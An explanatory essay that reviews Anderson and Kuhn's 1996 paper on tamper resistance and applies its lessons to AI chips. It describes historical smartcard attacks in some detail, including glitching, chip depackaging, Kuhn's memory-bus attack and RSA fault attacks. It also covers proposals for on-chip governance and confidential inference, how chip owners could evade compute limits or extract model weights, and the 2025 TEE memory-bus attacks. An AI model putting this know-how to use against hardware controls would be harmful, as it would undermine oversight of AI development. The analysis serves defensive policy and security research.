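# Anderson and Kuhn's "Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note" and the security of AI chips

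## What is tamper resistance, and what did Anderson and Kuhn ask about it?

A device is tamper resistant if its contents are hard to read or alter by physical or electrical interference. Bank cards, mobile phone SIM cards, satellite television cards and the computers in which banks keep their cryptographic keys all depend on tamper resistance. In *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note*, a short paper, Ross Anderson of Cambridge University and Markus Kuhn of Purdue University examined how well such devices protected their contents. The paper won the best paper award at the Second USENIX Workshop on Electronic Commerce, held in Oakland, California, in November 1996. Anderson and Kuhn concluded that trusting tamper resistance is problematic. People were routinely breaking smartcards, and even a chip that a government signals agency had described as the most secure processor generally available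 turned out to be vulnerable.

A lot of money already depended on these chips. Phone companies and satellite broadcasters had used smartcards in large numbers since the late 1980s, according to Anderson's chapter *Tamper Resistance* in the textbook *Security Engineering* (2020). Banks in France and South Africa adopted them in 1994, and by 1996 NatWest in Britain was testing Mondex, an electronic purse, which is a card that stores money. The argument for their security was weak. In 1986, when Anderson worked as a banker, he asked a smartcard salesman why the card was safe, and the salesman answered that the machinery to make one cost $20 million. Industry executives later told Anderson that until about 1995 none of their customers would pay for serious security.

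### Why hide a key in someone else's hands?

A cryptographic key is a secret number that lets its holder unscramble data or prove that a message is genuine. Pay-TV broadcasters cannot protect a key by giving it only to people they trust. They send the same scrambled signal to a whole continent, and each subscriber's decoder has to unscramble it on the spot, so the key has to be in the home of a subscriber who may want to watch channels without paying for them. Anderson's talk *The Correctness of Crypto Transaction Sets* (2001) describes this as one case of a general pattern in which engineers use tamper-resistant hardware precisely where the parties distrust each other.

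Prepaid electricity follows the same pattern, with a shopkeeper in the subscriber's place. Anderson, Bond and colleagues (2005), in *Cryptographic processors*, describe vending machines that sell electricity credit and hold the secret key of every local meter. Once the shopkeeper has sold a set amount, a protected counter stops the machine until the distributor authorises more. The machine should erase its keys if anyone interferes with the counter. The supplier can then place machines in student unions and village stores without much risk of ruin if a seller cheats or a thief takes a machine.

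How hard people will try to break a device depends on what they would gain. Anderson notes in his textbook chapter that a customer who breaks into a SIM card gains almost nothing, because the key inside only lets the holder charge calls to the customer's own account, but someone who breaks a pay-TV card can go into business selling forgeries.

Engineers tend to regard "tamper-proof", a word marketing departments like, as an aspiration, as Smith notes in *Tamper Evidence* (2011). They use narrower terms, which Steve Weingart, who worked on such devices at IBM, explains by analogy in *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (2000). *Tamper resistance* is like a bank vault, with thick steel, or circuitry too small and complicated to follow, that an attacker needs tools and effort to get through. *Tamper response* is like a burglar alarm. The device reacts automatically to interference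 it detects, for example by erasing its keys or disabling itself. *Tamper evidence* means that interference leaves a mark an inspector can find later. Weingart's example is white paint that bleeds red when scratched, which is useless if no inspector looks. Anderson and Kuhn use "tamper resistance" loosely enough to include alarms that erase keys, since those also exist to stop an attacker from reading the contents.

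Their paper deals mainly with two kinds of device. The first, the *smartcard*, is a complete computer on one chip, with a processor, memory and a serial connection, mounted on a plastic carrier. It keeps its keys in memory that holds its contents without power. Because the card draws its power from the reader, an alarm on the chip cannot work while an attacker has the card unpowered.

A *security module* is a protected computer that holds cryptographic keys and performs operations with them without revealing them. Many modules have a battery that keeps their alarms powered. The module also restricts what its users can do with the keys. Anderson, Bond and colleagues explain that in a cash-machine network, for example, it may allow users to check a customer's PIN but not to generate a PIN for a new account.

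### The bank's safe and the service engineer

Anderson and Kuhn begin with the VISA security module, which banks used to generate and check PINs. Anderson's 2001 talk gives an example of the calculation. The module encrypts the customer's account number with a secret "PIN key" and gets a string that starts A2CE. It turns the letters into digits, which gives 0224, then adds, digit by digit, an offset of 6565 stored on the customer's card to get the PIN, 6789. Anyone who has the PIN key and the data on a card can repeat this calculation. Banks locked it away from their own staff because a programmer who copied the key could work out every customer's PIN.

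The module is basically a safe with a microcomputer inside. When someone opens the lid, switches cut the power to the memory, erasing the keys. The module also gives the bank a legal advantage. When a customer disputes a withdrawal, the bank can claim that none of its staff had access to the PIN, so the customer must be responsible.

A service engineer could nevertheless get the keys in two visits. Engineers had legitimate reasons to open the lid, such as changing the batteries, and the bank's staff expected to reload the keys afterwards. On the first visit, the engineer would disable the tamper protection. The bank would then reload its keys, and the module would appear to work normally. On the next visit, the engineer could open the lid without cutting power to the memory, and take the keys.

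Banks knew of this weakness but did not consider it a problem, because they typically kept the modules under observation in a computer room and closely controlled service visits. In their view, the steel box and the people watching it protected the modules together, so the box only had to make an attack noticeable.

Anderson later came to doubt that having a guard watch the maintenance engineer was enough. A guard who does not understand the equipment cannot tell a repair from an attack, and the textbook chapter suggests that the engineer probably has unsupervised access for a short time even with a guard in the room. Without touching the alarm, one dishonest engineer persuaded managers to type the master keys into a laptop that was recording every keystroke. Manufacturers fixed the original weakness by moving the batteries outside the sealed core, so that nobody had an honest reason to open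 it. Any penetration of the core's sensing membrane then turned the device into what Anderson called a door-stop.

### The question, and the attackers

Anderson and Kuhn draw from the bank's case what they call the critical question, which is whether an opponent can obtain unsupervised access to the device. They credit the point to a talk that R. Morris gave at a Cambridge workshop in 1994. *Unsupervised access* means that the attacker has the device, with nobody watching, for as long as they like. Relatively simple measures may be enough if an opponent cannot get this access, as they were for the banks, but otherwise the device has to withstand every attack by itself.

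The second situation was becoming the usual one. Examples in the paper include pay-TV cards, tokens for prepayment meters, remote locks for cars and the SIM cards in mobile phones. An attacker can take many copies of any of these devices home. Anderson and Kuhn therefore assume throughout that every attacker has several copies of the target, and so can ruin some while learning how to open the next. They concentrate on getting keys out of chips and leave aside tampering with circuit boards, although it had already caused losses with electricity meters.

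The other thing a designer needs to know is who the opponent is. Here Anderson and Kuhn borrow a ranking that IBM engineers published in 1991:

- **Class I, clever outsiders.** They are often very intelligent, but they may know too little about the system and have only moderately sophisticated equipment. They tend to exploit an existing weakness instead of creating one. Amateur pay-TV hackers and students belong here.
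- **Class II, knowledgeable insiders.** They have specialised technical training, varying degrees of understanding of the system and potential access to most of it, often with highly sophisticated instruments. The paper names no example, but the bank's service engineer fits the description.
- **Class III, funded organisations.** They can assemble teams of specialists, pay for the most advanced analysis tools and recruit Class II attackers to help. The paper's example is a rogue state that tries to steal a nuclear weapon with commandos and the help of corrupted military personnel.

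A designer has to consider both an attacker's skill and money, which the ranking describes, and the attacker's opportunity, which Morris asked about. A rich intelligence agency that never gets access to the device may be less dangerous than a student who has ten of them and a free summer. By 1996 the classes had also begun to overlap. Anderson and Kuhn mention Class I attackers who got access to professional laboratory equipment through student projects. In the 2020 chapter Anderson calls the classification "a bit dated", since Class I attackers now rent Class III equipment and some university teams count as Class III themselves.

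### The same question for AI chips

The largest AI models run on specialised processors, housed by the thousand in data centres. These processors are far bigger and faster than smartcards, but they too depend on *firmware*, the low-level software that starts the hardware and controls what it does, and can hold secret keys. Some offer a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of the processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's operator. A TEE usually comes with *remote attestation*, in which the chip sends a distant party a signed statement about what software it is running. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a private key that should never leave the chip, and the distant party checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer vouches for. In 2005, well before the AI boom, Anderson, Bond and colleagues described plans to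 use the same idea by putting a small security chip in every PC, chiefly so that film and music companies could be sure they were sending their files to an unaltered player. Attestation can be trusted only while the private key stays secret, because anyone who extracts it can sign a false statement that looks exactly like a true one.

People have proposed two uses for AI chips with such features. The first is to keep *model weights* secret. These are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A developer that wants to run its model on another company's machines could send the weights in encrypted form and let only the chip decrypt them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists a stricter version among its research questions: how to ensure that code and weights run only on approved chips, and only after the chip itself has verified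 a licence.

The second job is to report or limit how the chips are used. This is usually called *on-chip governance*, or "hardware-enabled mechanisms", and covers mechanisms in AI chips or their immediate hardware. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, set out the idea in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). A chip might stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews its licence, or it might let its user prove how much computation went into training a model. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts twenty such mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Location checks have gone furthest politically. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) calls them a key proposal for enforcing export controls. In November 2026, a bill that would require them was under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill, according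 to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

In both jobs the attacker may be the chip's owner. An owner who runs someone else's model is in the same position as the pay-TV subscriber, who had a device containing a valuable secret and a motive to extract it. With reporting and limits, the rule applies to the owner, who might be a company that bought smuggled chips or a government that has promised to keep its training runs small. CNAS therefore uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around the mechanism, including an ordinary company evading a regulation. An owner who wants to steal weights has to get information out of the chip, but one who wants to escape a limit may only need the chip to keep computing while the restriction fails or the report is false.

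A developer that runs its own model in its own data centre, and fears only outside thieves, can rely on guards, locked doors and visitor logs much as the banks did for their computer rooms. This works because the guards work for the party that wants the keys kept safe. When the owner of the chips is the suspect, the guards work for the suspect and the locked doors keep inspectors out. The owner then has unsupervised access to thousands of identical chips for as long as they last, and a company or state that can afford them can also afford a Class III team. CNAS, which favours on-chip governance, acknowledges that manufacturers do not typically design the commercial versions of these features to stop a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware in hand.

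## How were smartcards and the "most secure" processor broken?

Most of the attackers Anderson and Kuhn describe had little money. One early pay-TV fraud needed only sticky tape. The broadcaster issued cards that could unscramble every channel, then sent signals over the air to switch off the channels a subscriber had not paid for. A card needs a fairly high voltage to erase anything in its permanent memory, and early cards took this voltage from the decoder through a separate contact. Subscribers covered the contact with tape, so the card could not record the change. They could then cancel their subscriptions and keep watching.

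Manufacturers responded by generating the voltage on the chip itself. This made the attack harder but not impossible, because an attacker could still find the right components under a microscope and destroy them, for example with a laser.

### Making a chip skip a check

Signals take time to travel through a chip, and some paths are slower than others. A clock, which is a regular electrical pulse, sets when the processor reads the results. If a pulse comes much too early, the processor reads some results before they are ready and carries out the wrong instruction. A brief change in the supply voltage can have the same effect. Engineers call such a disturbance a *glitch*. Anderson and Kuhn (1997) write in *Low Cost Attacks on Tamper Resistant Devices* that attackers typically replaced one pulse of a 5 MHz clock with one or more 20 MHz pulses, and that the idea seems to have come from pay-TV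 hackers.

A glitch that causes one wrong instruction can be enough to expose a card's keys. Many security chips run a short loop that sends an answer to the card reader one byte at a time, counting down the bytes that remain. If a glitch spoils the countdown, the loop continues past the answer and sends out the rest of the memory, which may include the keys. The attacker cannot predict which glitch will work, but can keep resetting the card and trying a slightly different one until an extra byte comes out. A glitch can also defeat a password check.

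Some chips had simpler weaknesses. A short drop in voltage sometimes unlocked the DS5000, a security processor made by Dallas Semiconductor, without erasing its secrets. At least one smartcard made its keys with a random number generator that produced almost all ones when the voltage was slightly low.

Anderson and Kuhn suggest writing software in which no single failed instruction can defeat the protection. Programmers did this in the 1950s because their computers were unreliable. A careful programmer who had just cut a number down to three binary digits would still check that it was no bigger than seven.

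### Why the alarms were off

Some chips had sensors for abnormal conditions, but these often went unused. One family of smartcard processors had a circuit to detect a slow clock, because an attacker who controls the clock can step through the program one instruction at a time. However, the clock signal also fluctuates wildly when a card powers up in normal use. The circuit raised so many false alarms that the card's operating system stopped using it, and application programmers were left to decide whether to use it themselves. Few did, and those who did found their cards became unreliable. Many voltage sensors ignored very short disturbances for similar reasons, which let glitches through.

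More expensive devices have the same problem. Anderson notes in his textbook chapter that if a bank's security module destroys its keys when frozen, it may not survive a flight, since an aircraft hold can get as cold as −40°C. His group bought some modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived.

Better sensors have not stopped glitching. In August 2024 Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, launched the RP2350, a cheap chip with detectors that halt it when they sense a glitch. The company offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the chip. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports that nobody won in the first month, so it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. It then received four valid entries. One came from Marius Muench, who took several months to find a working voltage glitch. Another contestant avoided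 the detectors by firing a laser at the back of the chip. Hextree, a security firm hired by Raspberry Pi, found that the detectors, at their highest setting, caught many voltage glitches but missed enough to leave an attack feasible. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Security through Transparency*, describe five successful attacks in all.

### Opening the chip

A smartcard's chip sits under a layer of hard resin. Anderson and Kuhn dissolved the resin with strong acid, which exposed the processor's surface but left it working and did not damage the stored data. The materials cost $30 at a pharmacy, and the method needed only school chemistry. Several undergraduates had reported success with it on a mailing list for amateur card hackers. Once the chip is exposed, an attacker can rest very fine needles on the wires between processor and memory and read the data as it passes.

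Smartcards had little to prevent this, and some other small processors were even easier to break. The bit that locked their memory was far enough from the rest of the memory that an attacker could erase only that bit with ultraviolet light.

Several hundred professional laboratories worldwide could do much more. At the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, researchers etched chips away one layer at a time, imaged each layer with an electron beam, and used software to turn the images into a circuit diagram. The Intel 80386, a processor used in personal computers, took them two weeks. They usually needed about six copies of a chip to get the diagram right.

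The most powerful tool was the *focused ion beam* workstation, which can cut the wires on a chip and lay down new ones. An attacker could use it to disconnect nearly all of the processor from the memory, leaving only the counter that steps through the addresses. The chip would then read out its whole memory in order, and the attacker could collect the contents with a single needle. Part of this account is second-hand, since Anderson and Kuhn write that they "understand" pay-TV pirates worked this way.

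These machines cost several million dollars, but attackers could rent time on them, and by 2020 Anderson put the price at about a hundred dollars an hour. The high price of the equipment was therefore a weak defence, contrary to what the salesman had told him in 1986.

### The Dallas chip

The DS5002FP, a close relative of the DS5000, was a harder target. Payment terminals and pay-TV systems used it to store keys and run secret programs. A European signals agency had called the series the most secure processors on general sale, and the manufacturer advertised "the most sophisticated security features available in any microcontroller".

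The designers of the "most secure" processor wanted more memory than would fit conveniently inside a small protected package, so they put the memory outside the chip and encrypted everything in it, including the addresses. The processor decrypted each byte as it fetched it, using a key that was different in every device and never left the chip. Between real memory accesses, the chip made dummy ones to confuse anyone watching the wires. An outside alarm could trigger a self-destruct pin that erased the key, and one version had a metal layer over the chip to block probing needles.

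Kuhn broke it without finding the key. He put a circuit between the processor and its memory, so that he could replace the encrypted bytes with his own. He did not know what his bytes would turn into when the chip decrypted them, but he could see how the chip reacted. The attack went as follows:

1. **Find one useful instruction.** The processor has a three-byte instruction that sends a value to an output port. The first two bytes give the command and the port, and the third is the value. Kuhn tried every combination of the first two encrypted bytes until the output changed whenever he changed the third.
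2. **Make a table.** He then tried all 256 possible values of the third byte and noted what came out for each. This told him how the chip decrypted any byte at that address.
3. **Move along.** The encryption was different at each address, so he needed more tables. He put a harmless one-byte instruction in front of the first one, which pushed everything along by one address, and searched again. This was quicker because he already had a table for one of the bytes.
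4. **Run a program.** With tables for several addresses in a row, he could encrypt a short program of his own. It made the processor decrypt its entire memory and send it to the output port.

Two bytes have 65,536 possible combinations. Kuhn's equipment could make over 300 attempts a second, so the first search took less than four minutes (65,536 ÷ 300 ≈ 218 seconds). Making a table took under a second. The later searches typically needed fewer than 2,500 attempts, or about eight seconds.

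The circuit cost less than $100, and a clip to attach it to the chip cost around $200. Kuhn also used an ordinary PC and the tools in a student laboratory at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg. He developed the attack in less than three months. He extracted all the secrets of some pay-TV systems and broke a code lock that Germany's federal agency for information security had set as a challenge. Anderson and Kuhn classed him as a Class I attacker, a clever outsider.

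Kuhn never attacked the cipher, because the chip held the correct key and would decrypt and run whatever bytes it received. A stronger cipher would not have stopped him. Anderson and Kuhn noticed statistical weaknesses in the chip's cipher but did not need them. The chip's byte-by-byte encryption did help Kuhn, because it meant each table had only 256 entries. Anderson notes that the iPhone 5c encrypts its memory in larger blocks and that this attack would not work on it.

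A tougher casing for the chip would not have helped either, because Kuhn worked on the wires outside it. A box with a tamper alarm around both the chip and its memory would have added another barrier, but the designers had encrypted the memory to avoid having to seal it in.

Kuhn published a full account of the attack in *IEEE Transactions on Computers* in 1998, so later attackers did not have to repeat his three months of work. Wilhelmsen and Kirkegaard (2017), in *Backing Up Firmware from Dallas Semiconductor DS5002FP*, used a version of the attack to copy the software of old devices such as arcade games. Finding the first instructions took them about two minutes, and copying 32,768 bytes took about four.

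Anderson and Kuhn call this a kind of *protocol attack*, meaning that each part of the system does its job but the rules for combining them leave a weakness. The Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993 so that the FBI could read encrypted messages, failed in a similar way. Its makers worked hard to hide the secrets inside it, but the check that tied the FBI's copy of the key to each message was only 16 bits long, which again gives 65,536 possibilities. The cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could keep trying until a useless copy of the key passed the check.

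### Faults, old keys and a dangerous command

In their 1997 paper, Anderson and Kuhn showed that a glitch could reveal a key even if the chip never sent out its memory. Other researchers had proposed using radiation to flip single bits of a chip's data, but nobody had shown that this worked in practice. Anderson and Kuhn instead used glitches to disrupt the chip's program, which was easier and revealed more.

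One of their examples is an attack on RSA, a widely used method for digital signatures. The signer has two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *n* along with a number *e*. A signature *S* on a message *M* is valid if *S*ᵉ and *M* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. To save time, a card may compute the signature separately for *p* and *q* and then combine the results. If a glitch spoils only the *q* half, *S*ᵉ − *M* is still divisible by *p* but not by *q*, so its greatest common divisor with *n* is *p*. Dividing *n* by *p* gives *q*, and the attacker can then work out the private key.

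A single faulty signature is enough to reveal the key, and almost any glitch during the calculation will produce one. A criminal shop could use its payment terminal to steal the key and still send the bank a correct signature, so neither the customer nor the bank would notice. The card can defend against this by checking its result before sending it. Anderson and Kuhn's attack on DES, the standard cipher of the time, needed between one and ten faulty outputs, while an earlier proposal needed about 200.

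Anderson and Kuhn also examined a bank's security module from the late 1980s. Opening the lid should have erased its master keys, but the memory had held them for so long that they reappeared almost unchanged when the module was switched on. About 5–10% of the bits were wrong, which is an estimate because the bank did not let them copy the keys. DES keys contain check bits that show which bytes have a single error, which could cut the search for the correct keys from about 2⁵⁰ steps to about 2³⁰. They advised banks to destroy old modules carefully.

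Another bank was changing its account numbers and wanted customers to keep their PINs, so it asked the manufacturer for a new command and received software that could calculate the offset needed to move a PIN from one account to another. The manufacturer warned that the software was dangerous and that the bank should remove it after use, but did not explain why, and the bank left it in place. About a year later, a programmer realised that he could get the offset for moving any customer's PIN to his own account and use it to work out the PIN. He reported the problem instead of exploiting it.

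### "Cost and delay"

Anderson and Kuhn conclude that it is imprudent to assume a chip can keep its design or its data from a capable, motivated opponent. The best-known version of this conclusion is that one can at most impose cost and delay. It comes from a senior official at an unnamed agency who had read an early draft of the 1996 paper. A senior scientist at a leading chip maker, also unnamed, held a similar view. Anderson and Kuhn also base their conclusion on the attacks and on what they could learn about how governments protect nuclear weapons.

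The attacks alone do not prove such a general claim, because most of the devices were cheap. The IBM 4758, a security module certified to the highest US government level, did much better. Anderson and his students tried hard to break it between 2000 and 2005. They extracted PINs and keys through flaws in its software but never found a way to attack its hardware. In 2020 he wrote that the best modules withstand all known types of physical attack.

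New types of attack keep appearing, though. In 2001 Anderson advised the chip maker Actel on a design with defences against the attacks known at the time. Several years later his colleague Sergei Skorobogatov found that he could read the chip's keys from the faint light it gives off as it works, using a detector sold to amateur astronomers.

Successive editions of Anderson's textbook give a rough idea of how much money and time it took to break a smartcard. Attackers broke everything in the late 1990s, and Kömmerling and Kuhn's *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (1999) still found little protection against the known attacks, although it proposed low-cost defences. By 2007 an attack could take a year and cost over a million dollars, with no certainty of success. In the 2020 edition Anderson expected the cost of cloning a card to fall to tens of thousands of dollars,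 and perhaps to thousands.

### Advice to designers

Since some devices will be broken, Anderson and Kuhn advise engineers to avoid any single point of failure. The worst is a *universal secret*, a key shared by many devices, because breaking one device compromises them all. Pay-TV cards often had such a key, so forging them could become a business. Public-key cryptography helps because each device can have its own private key. The only shared secrets the system then needs are the few keys that certify the others, and its operator can guard those heavily.

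A system should also keep working after attackers have broken a moderate number of devices. The electronic wallets of 1996 mostly relied on universal secrets stored in shops' terminals. Anderson and Kuhn wanted them to have a fallback mode like the one for credit cards, in which the bank reconciles every payment and circulates lists of stolen cards. In his workshop talk, Kuhn added that designers should make tamper resistance less important wherever they can.

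Finally, Anderson and Kuhn wanted devices to undergo hostile review, in which people try to break them, before customers relied on them. Nuclear weapons agencies insisted on such review, and the makers of prepayment electricity meters were starting to see its value, but banks resisted it. Pay-TV cards underwent it only after they were in use.

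## Can an AI chip keep secrets from the organisation that holds it?

Several writers on AI chips make Anderson and Kuhn's argument without citing their 1996 paper. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, writes that hardware security specialists generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation and its checks on firmware. Shavit adds that a chip's owner would certainly have that access. Shavit cites a 2005 Cambridge thesis by Sergei Skorobogatov, the colleague of Anderson's who read a chip's keys from the light it gave off, so the point comes from Anderson's laboratory, though not from his paper with Kuhn. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, cites Anderson's textbook chapter, but only as a reference on secure enclosures. None of the twelve notes in the published summary of the CNAS proposal mentions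 the 1996 paper. The link between these works and the paper is mostly a shared argument, so how far the warning applies depends on what each proposal requires the chip to do.

### Three proposals

CNAS wants every high-performance data-centre AI chip to contain a hardened security module. The module would check that the chip has valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require one, a current operating licence. If either check failed, the chip would not run. Owners would have to install security fixes because the module would reject outdated firmware. Current chips already have some of the parts. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and 4 years to do the remaining work, and expects physical security to be the hardest part. According to Ansari, CNAS allowed another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

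A licence in such a scheme is a signed message that lets one chip do a set amount of computation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how it might resist cheating. The chip stores the issuer's public key so that it can detect forged licences. Each licence names a particular device, so the owner can't use it on another chip, and has a serial number to prevent reuse.

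Petrie worries that a single module gives an attacker a single target, and proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block controls a minor but necessary operation, such as sending data left or right, and has an allowance of operations that is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer, which signs the number with a private key and returns it. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance, which then falls by one with every operation. At zero the block stops working, and the chip's calculations go wrong. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add about 0.5% to the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100 AI chip.

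CNAS and Petrie want to control what a chip does. *Confidential inference* is meant to keep a model's weights secret while someone else's hardware runs the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design in which the weights stay encrypted everywhere except inside a TEE:

1. The operator of the machine starts a program inside the TEE and copies the encrypted weights into it.
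2. The hardware produces an attestation, which identifies the program and includes a temporary public key.
3. A key server checks the attestation. If it approves, it encrypts the key to the weights so that only this program can read it, and sends it over.
4. The program decrypts the weights and runs the model.

The developer has to trust the attestation but not the operator, who may control the operating system, the network and the storage.

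### How much of the 1996 case applies?

O'Gara and colleagues borrow three adversarial settings from CNAS. In the *minimally adversarial* setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. *Covert* attackers will spend a lot but still want to avoid getting caught, and *open* attackers will spend a lot and do not care whether they are caught.

Petrie designs mainly to resist a secret private project with a billion dollars and good hardware engineers, and treats resisting a state that attacks openly as a more ambitious goal. Both attackers are Class III on IBM's scale, so even the easier case is in the hardest class that Anderson and Kuhn considered.

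These attackers also have the unsupervised access and the spare copies that Anderson and Kuhn assumed. Copies cost more than in 1996, when a pay-TV pirate could ruin a handful of cards for very little. An H100 has sold for roughly $30,000, so ruining twenty would cost about $600,000, which would deter a student but not a billion-dollar project.

AI chips are much harder to take apart than smartcards. The Intel 80386, which the Cavendish researchers mapped in two weeks, had about 275,000 transistors, and an H100 has nearly 300,000 times as many. Petrie notes that the smallest features on the newest chips are finer than most focused ion beam machines can resolve. To cut and rejoin wires as the pay-TV pirates did, an attacker would need rarer equipment and more patience.

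Kuhn, however, attacked the Dallas chip without having to open it, using the wires between the processor and its memory. In 2025, researchers successfully attacked modern servers at the same point.

### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

Engineers call those wires the *memory bus*. The TEEs in server processors encrypt the data that crosses it, much as the Dallas chip did. Three attacks published in autumn 2025 got past this protection:

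- **Battering RAM**, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham among others, broke the protections of Intel and AMD processors that use an older type of memory, DDR4. The equipment cost about $50.
- **WireTap**, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, extracted the attestation key from an Intel processor, also with DDR4 memory.
- **TEE.fail**, by many of the same people as WireTap, worked on the newer DDR5 memory and on current Intel and AMD TEEs. The equipment cost under $1,000.

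All three needed physical access to the server. TEE.fail also needed control of its operating system, which a server's owner has anyway.

TEE.fail matters for AI chips even though the researchers did not break into one. Nvidia's confidential computing relies on a second TEE in the server's main processor to check the AI chip's attestation. With keys taken from the main processor, the researchers could make an unprotected AI workload look protected.

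The chip makers replied that physical attacks are out of scope, meaning they never designed these products to stop them. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) had already described existing TEEs as insecure against physical attack, and noted that blockchain applications therefore relied on cloud companies to guard the machines.

The reply is reasonable if the customer trusts the cloud company's guards, but it is less helpful to a developer with dangerous weights to protect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that defines five levels of security for model weights. For the top two, which should withstand state-sponsored thieves, RAND calls for a TEE with protections against physical attacks. A product whose maker excludes such attacks probably would not qualify.

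In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* said that nobody knew how secure the TEEs on AI chips were, because outsiders had hardly tested them. The 2025 attacks were a partial test, and the TEEs did poorly.

### One broken machine or three thousand

The damage from a broken chip depends on what the chip was protecting. If it was protecting model weights, one break may be enough to expose the whole model, even though each chip holds only a slice of the largest models. In a confidential inference system, the key server releases the key to the whole model after checking an attestation. Someone with one stolen attestation key can write a program that falsely attests that it is running inside a TEE, and the server will send it the model key.

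The developer could configure the server to accept only particular machines, but that does not help if the thief owns them. The developer could also log every request and keep the server offline when nobody needs it, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest. But an owner with permission to run the model will still make legitimate requests, and can use one of them to carry out the theft.

The loss is also permanent. A broadcaster could send out new cards after pirates broke the old ones, but a developer cannot recall stolen weights. Shavit notes that people can copy a model's weights undetectably and run the model on consumer hardware, which no on-chip rule for data centres would cover.

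Evading a limit on training usually takes many more chips. Suppose an agreement forbids unreported training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that the US government used in a 2023 reporting rule. Shavit gives an H100's speed as 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 3.2 × 10²² a year. A run of that size would occupy about 3,200 chips for a year, or nearly 13,000 for three months. Real runs never use a chip's full speed, so the true numbers are higher. If every chip counts its own operations and signs its own reports, the owner gains almost nothing by breaking one chip and has to defeat all of them.

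This advantage depends heavily on where the limit lies. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, would need only ten H100s for a year on Shavit's figures. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) considers a stricter threshold of 10²⁴ operations, from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a data centre with 10,000 chips, 1% of the capacity would reach it in about 100 days. An evader would therefore need to alter about a hundred chips, which a small workshop could do. Better algorithms also reduce the advantage, because they lower the computation needed for a given ability.

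It also depends on the cost of attacking each additional chip. Once Kuhn had published his attack, repeating it took only minutes per device, and an owner could likewise reuse the same $1,000 of equipment on one server after another. AI servers commonly hold eight chips each, so 3,200 chips would fill about 400 servers. If the chips' reports relied on the server's main processor, as Nvidia's attestation does now, an owner might have to carry out 400 cheap attacks instead of 3,200 expensive ones. The work would be tedious, but a company that can run 400 servers can afford to hire technicians to do it.

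Finally, an attacker may find one secret that defeats all the chips. Modern chips mostly avoid the universal secrets of the pay-TV cards because each has its own key, but the keys used to vouch for the chips are still shared. In Petrie's scheme, anyone who steals the licence issuer's private key can approve unlimited use of every chip. This key is the most valuable secret, and it is at least out of the chip owner's hands, as Anderson and Kuhn advised. Petrie suggests splitting it between several parties and using different keys for different batches of chips.

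### What the security blocks add

Petrie's design makes each additional chip harder to attack. An attacker usually needs only one way in, but this design forces them to disable thousands of separate circuits without damaging the logic beside them, and then to repeat the work on the next chip. A glitch that defeats one circuit will probably not defeat the rest, particularly if they run their checks at random times. The design applies to hardware what Anderson and Kuhn advised for smartcard software.

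The main version of the block also contains no secret. It needs only the issuer's public key, which anyone may read, so techniques for extracting keys from chips are useless against it. An attacker has to change the chip instead, and repeat the change thousands of times. The 1996 warning therefore applies less to the off-switch than to confidential inference, but the off-switch doesn't help a developer who wants to hide weights.

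The blocks have so far been designed but not built. Ansari points out that they are spread across the surface of the chip with no protective boundary around them, and cites an assessment by Barnett and colleagues that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. Thousands of identical blocks would also share any design flaw, so an attacker who found one might not have to defeat each block separately. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several designs on each chip, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none.

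### Chips in honest hands

A developer that rents chips from an honest company is in the bank's position. The company's guards protect against physical attackers, and the TEE protects against those who come in through the network.

Attackers of the second kind are much more common. An intruder who has taken over the operating system, or an administrator with a stolen password, can read everything on an ordinary server, but a working TEE shows them only encrypted data. None of the three attacks of 2025 works from a distance, so they do not remove this benefit.

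Software attacks have also succeeded against TEEs. Plundervolt, an attack on Intel's SGX, used a control meant for tuning a processor's voltage and speed. As Gloria Z describes it, the attack caused errors in the processor's calculations, and those errors revealed keys. Anderson and Kuhn had produced similar errors in 1997 with equipment attached to a card, but Plundervolt needed only software. Manufacturers can patch flaws like this one, whereas in 1996 the usual remedy was a new card.

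The bank's case also had a weak point, the service engineer. Data centres constantly replace faulty parts, and a technician with a good reason to handle a server's memory has much the same opportunity as that engineer. An honest operator therefore has to control maintenance as well as who enters the building.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also list a use in which the developer installs its model on a customer's premises without sharing the weights. The customer holds the hardware and may want to extract the weights, just as a smartcard's holder may want to extract the card's secrets. The attacks of 2025 apply fully to this use.

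### Trusting the chip maker

Some researchers, including Lennart Heim, who studies how governments might regulate computing power, doubt that these mechanisms are ready even without physical attacks. Ansari reports that Heim and colleagues considered it impossible at the time to verify the details of a workload without looking at the customer's code or data, although they thought TEEs were getting closer. A separate paper that Heim co-wrote called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven". Better chips could overturn these judgements.

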